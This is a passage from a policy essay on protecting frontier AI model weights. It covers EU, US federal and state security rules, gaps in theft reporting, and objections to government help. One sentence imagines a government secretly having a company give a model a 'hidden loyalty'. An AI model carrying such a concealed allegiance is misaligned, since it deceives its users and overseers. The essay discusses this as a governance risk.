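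Some proposals would restore parts of these rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that companies first report their protections to the government, and that the government then tighten its requirements as models become more capable. The Cipher Brief suggests that the government work with companies on new rules for models stored or trained abroad.

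Government contracts can also impose security duties. In the defence law for 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, including protection against tampering and theft, and to apply it through contracts. Like RAND's approval for federal use, this approach is limited to companies that want government work.

The European Union imposes the clearest general duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

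The regulator has wide discretion over what counts as "adequate". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they must name the attackers they intend to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders. This requirement is close to SL3, so a company could probably satisfy the code without being able to stop China's best hackers.

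California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow the practices they describe. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A company can limit its obligations by promising little, but customers and journalists can compare its promises with those of its rivals. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

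California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a model and use it quietly for years without triggering this part of the law. Requiring developers to report every known theft of weights would be a small change and would give the government some of the evidence that is now missing.

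### Objections to sharing the work

A government that helps protect several companies also collects information about their weaknesses. If a regulator keeps every developer's security plan, a spy who breaches the regulator can learn about all of them. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments for American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they copied anything, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen the files.

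The small number of frontier developers makes this risk easier to reduce. Inspectors could read the plans at each company and take away only a short list of required repairs. Government red teams could also leave their full reports with the company. These measures would not prevent an inspector from becoming a spy, and an inspector who visited every company would be a valuable recruit.

Companies may also lose some of their independence. If a developer needs the government to clear its staff, approve its building and warn it of attacks, officials can punish it by delaying any of these. They might do so because the company refused to let the military use a model in a certain way, or because its chief executive criticised the president. Such pressure would be harder to apply if the help were governed by law, with officials required to give written reasons for their decisions and companies able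 to appeal, than if it were informal. Foreign customers might still worry that an American intelligence agency with access to the company's systems could read their data.

Dependence can also hide wrongdoing. For example, if a government secretly asks a company to give a model a hidden loyalty, an employee with a clearance may not be allowed to tell colleagues or journalists.

The most practical objection is that companies may work to pass audits rather than stop attackers. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that strict checklists can lead companies to assume they are secure once they complete every step. Existing standards also miss some of the defences that matter most for AI. The researchers compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with leading standards and found that several had no detailed standard, including confidential computing and a company's regular attempts to steal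 its own weights.

Flexible rules let a company choose how to reach a required result, but an inspector then has to judge whether its plan is good enough. The government may not have many people who can do that for a frontier AI data centre. Test attacks help because they show whether the defences work in practice. The attackers would have to vary their methods and arrive without warning, so that companies don't prepare only for the test. Someone would also need the authority to make the company fix the weaknesses they found.
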